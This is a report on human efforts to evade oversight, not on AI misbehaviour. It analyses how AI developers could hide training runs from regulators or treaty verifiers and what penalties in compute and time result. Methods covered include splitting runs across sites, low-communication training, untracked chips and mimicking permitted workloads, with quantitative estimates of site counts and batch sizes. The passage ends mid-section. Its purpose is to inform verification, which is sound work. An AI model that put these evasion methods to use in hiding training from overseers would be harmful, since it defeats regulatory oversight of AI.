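# Compute and time penalties of disguising an AI training run

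## What a disguised training run is and why its cost matters

A disguised training run is AI training that the developer hides from people entitled to know about it. The developer is the evader, which may be a company subject to domestic law or a state bound by a treaty. The verifier is the regulator, treaty body or rival state that checks for undeclared training. Hiding a run usually means giving up the fastest training conditions, so the evader needs more chips or more time, or ends up with a weaker model. The size of this penalty matters because verifiers will seldom be able to rule out every disguise and may have to decide which ones to tolerate.

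*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to monitor AI training through the chips that perform it. It assumes a "covert adversary", an actor who may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only while still appearing to comply. Open defiance is a separate problem. Shavit argues that monitoring should focus on training because making a dangerous model takes a large stock of specialized chips, which leaves traces, whereas anyone who holds the finished model can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

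### How training works, and why it favors one large cluster

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts in a repeated cycle. The chips run a batch (a portion of the training text) through the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). They compare the predictions with the real text, then work backward through the model to compute gradients, which show which way and how strongly to change each parameter to reduce the error. Then they adjust every parameter slightly. A large run repeats this cycle with new batches thousands or millions of times over weeks or months.

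Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers make many full copies of the model, called replicas, and give each a share of the batch. Each replica computes gradients from its share. The replicas then pool their gradients and apply the same combined update, so they all start the next step identical. Engineers call this data parallelism. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe it as straightforward but say it needs more bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries per second) as models grow.

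A model with 70 billion parameters has 70 billion gradients, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them once over a one-gigabit-per-second internet line takes about 19 minutes. Over 100,000 updates, the sending alone would take about three and a half years. Links inside a cluster are hundreds or thousands of times faster, so each exchange takes seconds or less. Chips do no useful work while they wait for gradients, which is the main reason to put them all in one place.

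Chips within a replica exchange even more data than replicas exchange with each other. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide each replica among many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another throughout every step. A run is therefore easiest to divide at the boundaries between replicas.

Developers do split training runs across data centers for commercial reasons. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained across several data centers, though the companies have not published the distances between them. They expect more developers to do the same because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site. Training in several places therefore does not prove concealment, and an evader can use techniques that honest developers have paid to improve.

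Serving a finished model to users, known as inference, puts much less load on the links. The chips run only the forward half of the cycle, so there are no gradients for replicas to pool. Each replica processes its own users' requests, and the traffic in and out is mostly their questions and the model's answers. Chips that hold parts of the same replica still exchange data, but two replicas in different cities need no connection. Several verification proposals rely on this difference, since limiting traffic between groups of chips would hamper training far more than inference.

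### Counting the compute

Most rules on training count arithmetic. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, and a run's training compute is the total number it uses. For the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the cycle described above. For each token, the forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six. Seferis and Fist credit the figure to Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 paper introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Shavit lists the model at 5.76 × 10^23.

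Dividing the number of operations in a training run by a chip's speed gives the chip time it needs. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision Shavit assumes. At that speed, Chinchilla took the equivalent of about 6,700 H100-days, or 19 chips running for a year. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, so they need more chips or more time.

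### What verifiers want to know, and where the thresholds lie

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the verifier's task in two. The first part is to check that the developer described its declared uses of large-scale compute accurately and that those uses comply with the rules. The second is to check for undeclared uses, either in data centers the verifier already knows about or in hidden ones. A disguised run can defeat the first part by passing under a false description, or the second by never appearing in the records of compute use.

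A verifier might also ask what data went into a model, how much of the training used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for good outputs), or how it scores on tests of dangerous skills. Total compute gets the most attention because it roughly tracks capability and an outsider can bound it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Two laws and one prominent treaty proposal show the range of compute thresholds.

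The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so belongs in the class with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives this threshold. The Commission can amend it as technology changes. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models about to cross the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to one. Since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

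California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The department must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to change this definition. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. These laws deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California may go further. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor proposed in November that the state set baseline standards and require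 independent testing at every stage of training. A state with those powers would need a way to find out about unreported training.

The strictest of the three numbers comes from a proposed treaty and has no legal force. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. They chose low numbers because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because several capable models used only slightly more than 10^24 FLOP (they estimate about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1). They concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including this one at 10^24 and others at 10^25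 and 10^27.

The last column below applies Shavit's chip speed to each threshold. It assumes every chip runs at peak speed, so the numbers double at half that speed.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence of exceeding it | H100s needed to reach it in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, lower line | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | Fewer than 1 |
| Same draft, upper line | 10^24 | Prohibition | About 32 |
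| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | About 320 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties of a frontier developer | About 3,200 |

These numbers are small compared with the world's stock of chips. Baker and colleagues analyze only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand H100s at full speed for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so the methods they assess suit the European and Californian thresholds much better than the treaty's. Scher and colleagues try to address this by also prohibiting any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations.

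### Four kinds of disguise

Seferis and Fist call arranging work to avoid oversight "compute structuring", by analogy with depositors who split up large sums to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Their categories overlap with the four that matter for estimating compute and time penalties.

- Splitting the run across sites means dividing it among several data centers or cloud accounts, so that no single one appears to hold a large run.
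- Moving work to unmonitored processors means using chips that the verifier does not track, such as older or consumer models, which are usually less efficient for training.
- Imitating permitted workloads means making training look from outside like something the rules allow, for example inference or a weather simulation.
- Communicating rarely means letting replicas train separately for many steps between exchanges, so that the heavy traffic typical of training largely disappears.

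An evader can combine them, and the last makes the first much easier. Kryś and colleagues report that low-communication methods, developed for legitimate training over long distances, often cut communication between replicas by up to a factor of 500. They add that the methods do not reduce the compute a run needs.

Researchers disagree about how well verifiers could detect all this. Seferis and Fist think detection is probably feasible if cloud providers identify their customers, record basic measurements of each job and share them with a regulator. Kryś and colleagues reply that work on customer identification and workload monitoring is moving too slowly given the risk. Seferis and Fist's proposal also assumes that the evader rents its chips, so it would do little against a state that owns them.

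Finding hidden chips is harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which located the facilities holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence service should do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as violations come to need less compute.

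### Why a costly disguise may be tolerable

Those gaps would be fatal to most agreements if verifiers had to make evasion impossible, but Seferis and Fist aim only to make it too slow. They assume that a typical frontier run lasts about 100 days and that no developer will accept much more than 18 months. If oversight stretches a run to three years or more, they consider the result "effectively safe", because the state of the art will have moved past the evader's model and the authorities will have had time to react. On the same chips, a disguise would have to slow a 100-day run about elevenfold to reach three years. A fivefold slowdown would keep it under 18 months. An evader could use spare chips to recover some of the lost time, so the number of chips it can hide matters as much as the slowdown.

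Like delay, wasted compute can limit the harm from a disguised run. Shavit suggests that missing a violation of less than twice the permitted compute may have limited consequences, since a model's prediction error falls only slowly as compute grows. Suppose a treaty allows 10^24 FLOP and an evader secretly uses 6 × 10^24, six times the limit, but the disguise makes the run four times less efficient than open training in one good cluster. The resulting model is about as good as one trained openly with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within Shavit's margin. That margin is only a rule of thumb from a footnote, and Shavit warns elsewhere in the paper that scaling laws do not yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

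Both arguments are strongest when the worry is that an evader will overtake everyone else. They are weaker when the worry is a particular capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, which is just as dangerous if it arrives three years late. In that case, delay only gives others time to prepare. The evader may also be able to do more as time passes, because better algorithms and data keep increasing what a given amount of compute can achieve. That is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as the size of training runs.

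## Defining the baseline and breaking the penalty into factors

The penalty factor is the compute a disguised run uses divided by the compute an honest baseline would use to produce an equally good model. The honest baseline is the same training done openly in one well-connected cluster. At a factor of 4, the evader wastes three-quarters of its compute. To estimate the factor, an analyst must first settle what counts as equally good, how efficient the honest run would be, and what chips, network links and time the evader has.

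### Setting up the comparison

A verifier enforcing a legal threshold can take its target from the law. A run that performs 10^25 operations crosses the European threshold however poor the resulting model is. A verifier worried about what the model can do needs a target based on quality, usually pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss changes smoothly with compute, so an analyst can convert one into the other. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A penalty calculated from loss therefore covers only pretraining. Compute targets also become outdated. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations. An evader with comparable algorithms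 would therefore not need more than that to build a frontier model.

The honest run has inefficiencies of its own. Its total compute is

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually deliver. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, takes this formula from the guidelines to the EU's AI Act and estimates utilization at 0.85 in one stage of training and 0.35 in another. An analyst who compares a disguised run at 40 percent of peak speed with an imaginary honest run at 100 percent will blame the disguise for losses that every developer suffers.

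Data movement does not yet slow the honest run much. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that, for a three-month run, it begins to lower utilization significantly only above about 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times California's threshold. The honest developer can also choose the best model size for its compute. The rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla work is 20 training tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the same law in *Chinchilla Scaling* and put the best ratio at 25.6.

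Assumptions about the evader, such as how much compute it can hide, matter at least as much. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their compute by purpose, and argue that robust auditing could limit the error in these logs to about 6 percent even under strong adversarial pressure. If all of that error were hidden training and the penalty factor were 4, the hidden training would achieve as much as ordinary training on 1.5 percent of the company's compute.

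Another is how long it can wait. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

maximum time = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

If a run lasts longer than that, a rival who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money finishes with a better model. At current growth rates the limit is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed progress as sharply as Rahman assumes, it would be 740 days, which is how long the evader has in the results below. The evader is well funded, keeps every site below the size at which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would require registration, and connects the sites over ordinary internet lines.

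### Three ways of paying

Suppose the honest run would take 1,000 chips 100 days and the penalty factor is 4.3. The evader can finish in the same 100 days with 4,300 chips, keep its 1,000 chips and take 430 days, or use 2,000 chips for 215 days. It can also use only 1,000 chips for 100 days and accept a model as good as one trained honestly on 23 percent of the compute. These are alternative ways to absorb the same penalty, so an analyst who reports that a run needs 4.3 times the chips and also 4.3 times as long has counted the penalty twice.

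In practice the three penalties are not quite equal. If extra chips mean extra sites, there are more replicas to coordinate and each chip contributes less. Extra time avoids that problem, but if limited memory at each site keeps the model from growing, the extra months only allow training a model that is already too small on more text. The factor must therefore be recalculated for each plan.

### Where the compute goes

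Training slows down when chips wait for data from other sites. Utilization relative to the honest baseline measures this loss. If chips do useful work half as much of the time as in the baseline, the run needs twice as much chip time. The run performs no extra operations, so its FLOP count stays the same.

Learning lost per unit of compute is a separate factor, in which the chips stay busy but each operation improves the model less. Most of the evidence comes from DiLoCo, a family of low-communication training methods that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data-parallel training on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. At 2.4 billion parameters, the final loss was 1.1 percent higher for DiLoCo with eight replicas than for data-parallel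 training.

Making up that 1.1 percent takes about 25 percent more compute, because loss falls slowly with scale. In these experiments it fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.048. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same study to estimate that going from one replica to eight takes 1.5 times the compute, and extrapolates to 6 times for 10,000. Part of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of baseline. DiLoCo with a single replica saves no communication, yet Charles and colleagues found that it slightly beat ordinary training at every size, by a margin worth about 8 percent of compute for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. An honest developer could also use single-replica DiLoCo, so it belongs in the baseline.

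The evader may also have to train a model of the wrong size. The Chinchilla law, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, set it out, is

loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

E is the loss that no model can get below, and researchers fit A, B, α and β to experimental results. Compute grows with both parameters and tokens, so on a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text. Training a model that is too small for its budget on the extra text is called overtraining, and it improves the model only a little.

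Modest errors in model size add little compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most about 20 percent more compute. The penalty also depends on the kind of model. According to *Abra* (2026), a study of image generators, overtraining one by a factor of two raises its loss by less than 0.5 percent, while even modest overtraining substantially harms language models.

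Finally, some capacity may go on cover, meaning work that a site does only to look legitimate. If a fifth of the chip time goes on cover, the evader needs 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 times as much. Counted in chip time, the whole penalty is

penalty factor = 1 ÷ (relative speed × learning efficiency × model-size efficiency × share of capacity left for training)

### When the factors multiply

Multiplying the factors is safe when each stays about the same whatever the others are, and when each measurement isolates one source of inefficiency. Charles and colleagues tested an important case by training models on 1, 4 and 16 times the Chinchilla amount of text. The curves of loss against compute for DiLoCo and ordinary training stayed essentially parallel, so spreading the run over several replicas raised the loss by about the same proportion whether or not the model was overtrained. That supports multiplying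 learning efficiency by model-size efficiency, at least for the sizes they tested and up to four replicas.

Speed and learning are harder to separate because both depend on how often replicas synchronize. Replicas that synchronize less often spend less time waiting but drift further apart, so an evader can reduce one loss by accepting more of the other. Combining the speed loss from frequent synchronization with the learning loss from rare synchronization overstates the penalty, because no single run would have both.

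An experiment can also measure several penalties at once. Charles and colleagues varied the number of replicas but always synchronized them every 30 steps. The gap they measured between eight replicas and ordinary training therefore already includes the penalty for infrequent synchronization, and multiplying it by a separate factor for that penalty would count it twice.

### Rahman's efficiency model

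Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has put most of these losses into a single simulator. It starts from raw compute, the operations the chips actually perform on training, and applies two discounts:

local-equivalent compute = raw compute × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

The first discount, η, covers what the run loses by being spread out. The second, χ, covers the loss from training too small a model on too much data. Quality-adjusted compute is the same thing as effective compute, the honest-baseline compute that would give an equally good model, so the penalty factor counted in operations is 1 ÷ (η × χ). η is itself a product of up to four terms:

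- η_H is the loss from synchronizing rarely. Rahman models it as 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of steps between synchronizations and α shrinks as models grow. With α at 0.05 and H at 50, it is about 0.91. It costs the modeled runs between 2 and 10 percent.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates that replicas exchange, which makes them slightly inaccurate. The default is 0.99.
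- η_rep is the loss from averaging replicas that have learned from different data and moved in different directions. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and dominates most of the runs.
- η_act applies only when one replica spans more than one site. It covers the damage from compressing the intermediate results that pass between those sites and the time chips lose waiting for them. Otherwise it equals 1.

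Rahman calibrates both η_H and η_rep partly on the experiments by Charles and colleagues, so some double counting is likely, but a term worth at most 10 percent cannot distort the total much. η does not account for idle chips, apart from the waiting included in η_act, and the model has no term for cover.

The table gives Rahman's results and the raw compute and penalty factor calculated from them. Each target is an amount of local-equivalent compute. An overtraining ratio of 7 means training on seven times the ideal number of tokens per parameter.

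| Target (FLOP) | Raw compute | η | χ | Overtraining ratio | Effective compute | Penalty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 5.7 × 10^24 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.4 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 0.625 | 7 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 4.3 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 8.1 × 10^25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 21 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 10.5 |
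| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 26 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 31 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 8 |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 51 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 12 |

At the treaty draft's limit of 10^24, the penalty for disguise is small, at 1 ÷ (0.80 × 0.98), or about 1.3. It rises quickly above that limit because the sites cannot grow. Adding compute therefore requires more sites and more replicas, which lowers η. The model still has to fit in the memory available at a site, so most of the additional compute goes into training on more text, which lowers χ. From the 10^25 row to the GPT-4 row, the evader's raw compute triples, but its effective compute rises by only about 20 percent.

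The penalty depends heavily on whether the target is a number of raw operations or a level of model quality. The run in the 10^25 row only matches the quality of an honest run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. To match an honest run of 10^25 FLOP, the evader would need a run between the GPT-4 and Llama rows, where the penalty is 10 to 20 instead of 4.3. But the evader crosses the European threshold after 10^25 raw operations, when its model is still much weaker.

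Above the Llama row, the penalty falls because the most efficient setup uses a different training method. Each group of sites shares one replica, and the replicas synchronize several times as often. They therefore drift apart less, and η recovers to about 0.4 despite the new loss in η_act. But χ keeps falling, so the penalty rises again to 12 by 10^26.

This recovery appears only when the penalty is measured in operations. The Llama and 10^26 runs both perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, but the hardware for the 10^26 run costs almost nine times as much. Assuming the chip speeds Rahman lists and a run of the full 740 days, the chips work at about 40 percent of peak speed in the Llama run and at less than 3 percent in the 10^26 run, where they are idle most of the time. Measured in chip time against an honest run at 40 percent of peak speed, the penalty for the 10^26 run is about 180. In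 Rahman's bandwidth results, the slowest links likewise give a penalty of only 2.5 in operations but the highest hardware cost. Rahman chose each setup to minimize cost, so none of these figures is the lowest penalty an evader could achieve.

Combining η and χ may create a larger double count. The overtraining ratios are based on all the tokens the chips process, before any discount for η. But if η is 0.15, the Llama run arguably learns only as much as an honest run on 15 percent of the text, which would make it overtrained by a factor of about 4, not 26. Judging by the values of χ that Rahman gives for other ratios, χ would then be about 0.75 and the penalty about 9 instead of 20. The parallel curves that Charles and colleagues found support Rahman's treatment, but they come from runs with at most four replicas. At this scale, a range of 9 to 20 is more defensible than either number alone.

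### Developers who overtrain by choice

χ measures the evader against a developer who wants the lowest loss for a given training budget, and few developers want exactly that. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company expecting many users will spend extra on training to save on every later answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Llama 3 8B as an example, at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, while Epoch AI lists the much larger Qwen2-72B at about 96. The disguised run at 10^25 has about 180. That is seven times the Chinchilla ideal but less than twice what Qwen2's developers chose freely.

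Roberts and colleagues extended this reasoning to models that get several attempts at each problem. An attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts with the same amount of compute. They fitted their law to 106 models of up to 901 million parameters and found that, when inference compute is counted, the best model is far smaller and more overtrained than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The models they then trained this way outperformed Chinchilla-style models given the same inference compute. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, although overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

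Rahman agrees that quality-adjusted compute is too pessimistic when overtraining is modest. The honest baseline should instead use the ratio its developer would have chosen. If that developer would have overtrained as much, χ drops out and the penalty is 1 ÷ η, which is 2.7 at 10^25 instead of 4.3. For most companies the penalty lies between those figures. The correction is less convincing at 10^26, where Rahman's figures imply about 235 trillion tokens, roughly sixteen times what DeepSeek-V3 used. An evader without that much text would have to repeat data, and neither η nor χ includes the loss from repetition.

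## How far training can be split before larger batches stop helping

Each site in a split run needs a minimum amount of text per update to keep its chips busy. Once every site's share of the batch reaches that minimum, another site can join only if the whole batch grows. A hundred sites that each need at least 500,000 tokens per update need a combined batch of at least 50 million tokens, whether or not the model learns well from batches that large.

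A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient. The text in a batch is only a sample, so its gradient is the true gradient (the one all possible text would give) plus random noise. Quadrupling the batch halves the typical size of the noise. While the noise is much larger than the true gradient, doubling the batch makes each update almost twice as useful, so the run needs about half as many updates. Once the noise is small, two separate batches would give nearly the same gradient, so computing the second adds almost nothing.

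### The trade-off between steps and text

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this intuition into a formula. Suppose an update moves the weights by ε times the measured gradient. The expected fall in loss is

fall in loss = ε × g² − ½ × ε² × (c + n ÷ B)

Here g is the length of the true gradient, c measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction, n measures the noise from a single example, and B is the batch size. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise makes worse. The best choice of ε is g² ÷ (c + n ÷ B), and it gives

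fall in loss = largest possible fall ÷ (1 + (n ÷ c) ÷ B)

The ratio n ÷ c is itself a batch size. At that size, an update achieves half of what a noise-free update would. If the ratio stays roughly constant during the run, it equals the critical batch size, B_crit. The number of steps (updates) needed to reach a given loss is then

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B)

Each step uses B tokens, so multiplying by B gives the text the run needs:

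tokens = E_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit), where E_min = S_min × B_crit

S_min is the number of steps a run would need even with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of tokens it would need with very small batches. Compute is proportional to tokens, so the last column below also measures compute.

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of S_min | Tokens, as a multiple of E_min |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × B_crit | 6 | 1.2 |
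| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × B_crit | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 | 11 |

A developer who raises the batch size from B_crit to 4 × B_crit with four times as many chips finishes 37.5 percent sooner but uses 2.5 times the compute. Even larger batches save little more time, because the run needs at least S_min steps.

The derivation covers only one update and assumes plain gradient descent with the best possible step size. McCandlish and colleagues call many of their assumptions unfounded, but the curve fitted most of their training runs well. Across the eight tasks they tested, the critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small image model to more than 10 million observations for an agent that played the video game Dota 2. Their only language model was small and used an architecture older than the transformer.

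The formula also implies that the smallest batch always makes the best use of text, a known flaw, since very small batches do worse in practice. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) avoids this by giving batch size and number of steps separate terms in its law for loss, which produces a best batch size that grows with the amount of text. Published estimates of the exponent for that growth range from 0.38 to 0.69. At 15 trillion tokens, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 used, the resulting estimates of the best batch size range from 7 million to 100 million tokens. The honest baseline is therefore uncertain too, because its developer would choose a batch near the best size.

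### How the critical batch size grows

Three studies have measured the critical batch size in transformer language models. D is the number of training tokens.

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Definition of critical | Result, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 85 million to 1.2 billion | Run needs 20 percent more text | 22.9 × D^0.47 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 111 million to 3.3 billion | Run needs twice the text | 96 × D^0.462 |
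| Merrill and colleagues | 1 billion and 7 billion | Loss begins to rise | Levels off near 17 million |

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the effect of model size from that of data. With the text fixed at 3 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew only as model size to the power 0.087, so a model ten times larger could use a batch about 22 percent larger. When they fixed the model at 302 million parameters and varied the amount of text, the exponent was 0.47, so quadrupling the text almost doubles the critical batch size. A likely reason is that the true gradient shrinks during training while the noise does not, so longer runs spend more of their time in a phase where averaging helps.

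Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained about 400 models. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against the amount of training text and used it to find how much text it took to reach a target loss. They then fitted the trade-off formula to the results. For one model with 610 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, loss was lowest, at 2.563, with batches of about half a million tokens. It was 2.637 with batches of 4.1 million tokens, close to the critical size, and 2.891 with batches four times that size.

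The first two laws have different coefficients largely because they define the critical batch size differently. Zhang's is the size at which a run needs 20 percent more text, while Bergsma and colleagues use the size at which it needs twice as much. By the trade-off formula, the second is five times the first. Bergsma and colleagues therefore multiply Zhang's estimate by five, which brings its coefficient within 19 percent of their own. An analyst who forgets this conversion will get the number of sites wrong by a factor of five. Bergsma and colleagues also compared their law with an older experiment on the language model BERT. The law predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens, and in the experiment, raising the batch size from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens gave no speedup.

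In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the training of two OLMo models, continued each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. This critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. They say it is unclear whether this pattern fits the roughly square-root growth found by the other two studies. The plateau may partly reflect the method, because at that size 2 billion tokens allow only about 120 updates for the loss to recover from the change in batch size. Merrill and colleagues note that a longer window could give larger estimates.

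They also found that estimates based on gradient noise were several orders of magnitude below the actual critical batch size, although McCandlish and colleagues had used gradient noise to predict it to within an order of magnitude. A verifier should therefore rely on training experiments rather than noise measurements.

In a direct test, Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model three times on about 650 billion tokens. A constant batch of 17 million tokens ended with a loss only 0.002 higher than a constant batch of 4 million. By the refitted Chinchilla law, closing that gap would take about 6 percent more text, whereas Bergsma's formula predicts that the larger batch would need about 40 percent more. The third run began with the small batch and doubled it twice as the critical size grew. It took 43 percent fewer steps than the small-batch run and reached a slightly lower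 loss. With only one run of each kind, this is weak evidence against the formula, but it suggests the penalty below the critical size may be milder than the formula implies. An analyst should also assume that a competent evader increases the batch gradually.

Frontier runs use far more tokens than these experiments did. Zhang and colleagues trained on at most about 25 billion tokens. The longest run by Bergsma and colleagues used 549 billion, but they compared many batch sizes only in runs of up to about 140 billion, roughly a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Extrapolated to 15 trillion tokens, Bergsma's law gives a critical batch size of 118 million tokens, and Zhang's, after conversion, gives 179 million. Merrill's plateau would leave it at 17 million, or perhaps 80 million if the point where loss begins to rise corresponds to Zhang's 20 percent criterion.

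### Newer optimizers

All three studies used Adam or its variant AdamW as the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Several leading developers have since switched to Muon, which adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole instead of rescaling every weight separately. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that the developers of Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used it.

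The newer methods seem to tolerate larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens in which raising the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best loss by no more than 0.004. In the AdamW runs by Bergsma and colleagues on 12 billion tokens, a batch of 2 million tokens raised the loss by about 0.03. The models and data differ, so only the direction of the comparison is reliable.

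The largest test is NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which covers models of up to 72 billion parameters trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. It reports that Muon and another newer optimizer, SOAP, stayed stable and efficient at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW degraded. On 3 trillion tokens, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon scored about as well on most benchmarks with batches of 75 million tokens as with 25 million. This shows that very large batches are usable, but they may still require more text. Under Bergsma's law, the larger batch should need 1.6 times as much, and this late in a run, that much extra text lowers the loss by only about 0.01, a difference that might not show up on such benchmarks.

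*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared five optimizers on 1.7 billion tokens, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP was best at batch sizes up to 1 million tokens but fell to third at 2 million. The paper also tested 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings as the batch grows, and none worked best across both language and image tasks. An evader who jumps to an unusually large batch may therefore need extra test runs or end up training with poor settings. But the experiments also suggest that the large-batch penalty could fall further. After a sixteenfold increase in batch size partway through training, restoring small-batch updates in 0.001 percent of directions removed up to 59.5 percent of the resulting loss gap in the short term. The critical batch size depends on the training method, so a verifier has to re-estimate it as methods improve.

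### Counting the sites

An analyst can turn these measurements into a number of sites in four steps:

1. Estimate how many tokens the target run needs.
2. Use that number to estimate the critical batch size, as a range.
3. Estimate the smallest batch that each site can process efficiently.
4. Divide the critical batch size by the site's batch.

An undisguised run of 10^25 FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio would train a model of 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. Bergsma's law gives a critical batch size of about 76 million tokens, and Zhang's gives 114 million after conversion. If each site needs at least 500,000 tokens per update, about 150 to 230 sites can contribute before the batch exceeds the critical size.

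The penalty also depends on the honest developer's batch, because that run wastes some text too. If its batch is B₀, the penalty from batch size alone is

penalty = (1 + B ÷ B_crit) ÷ (1 + B₀ ÷ B_crit)

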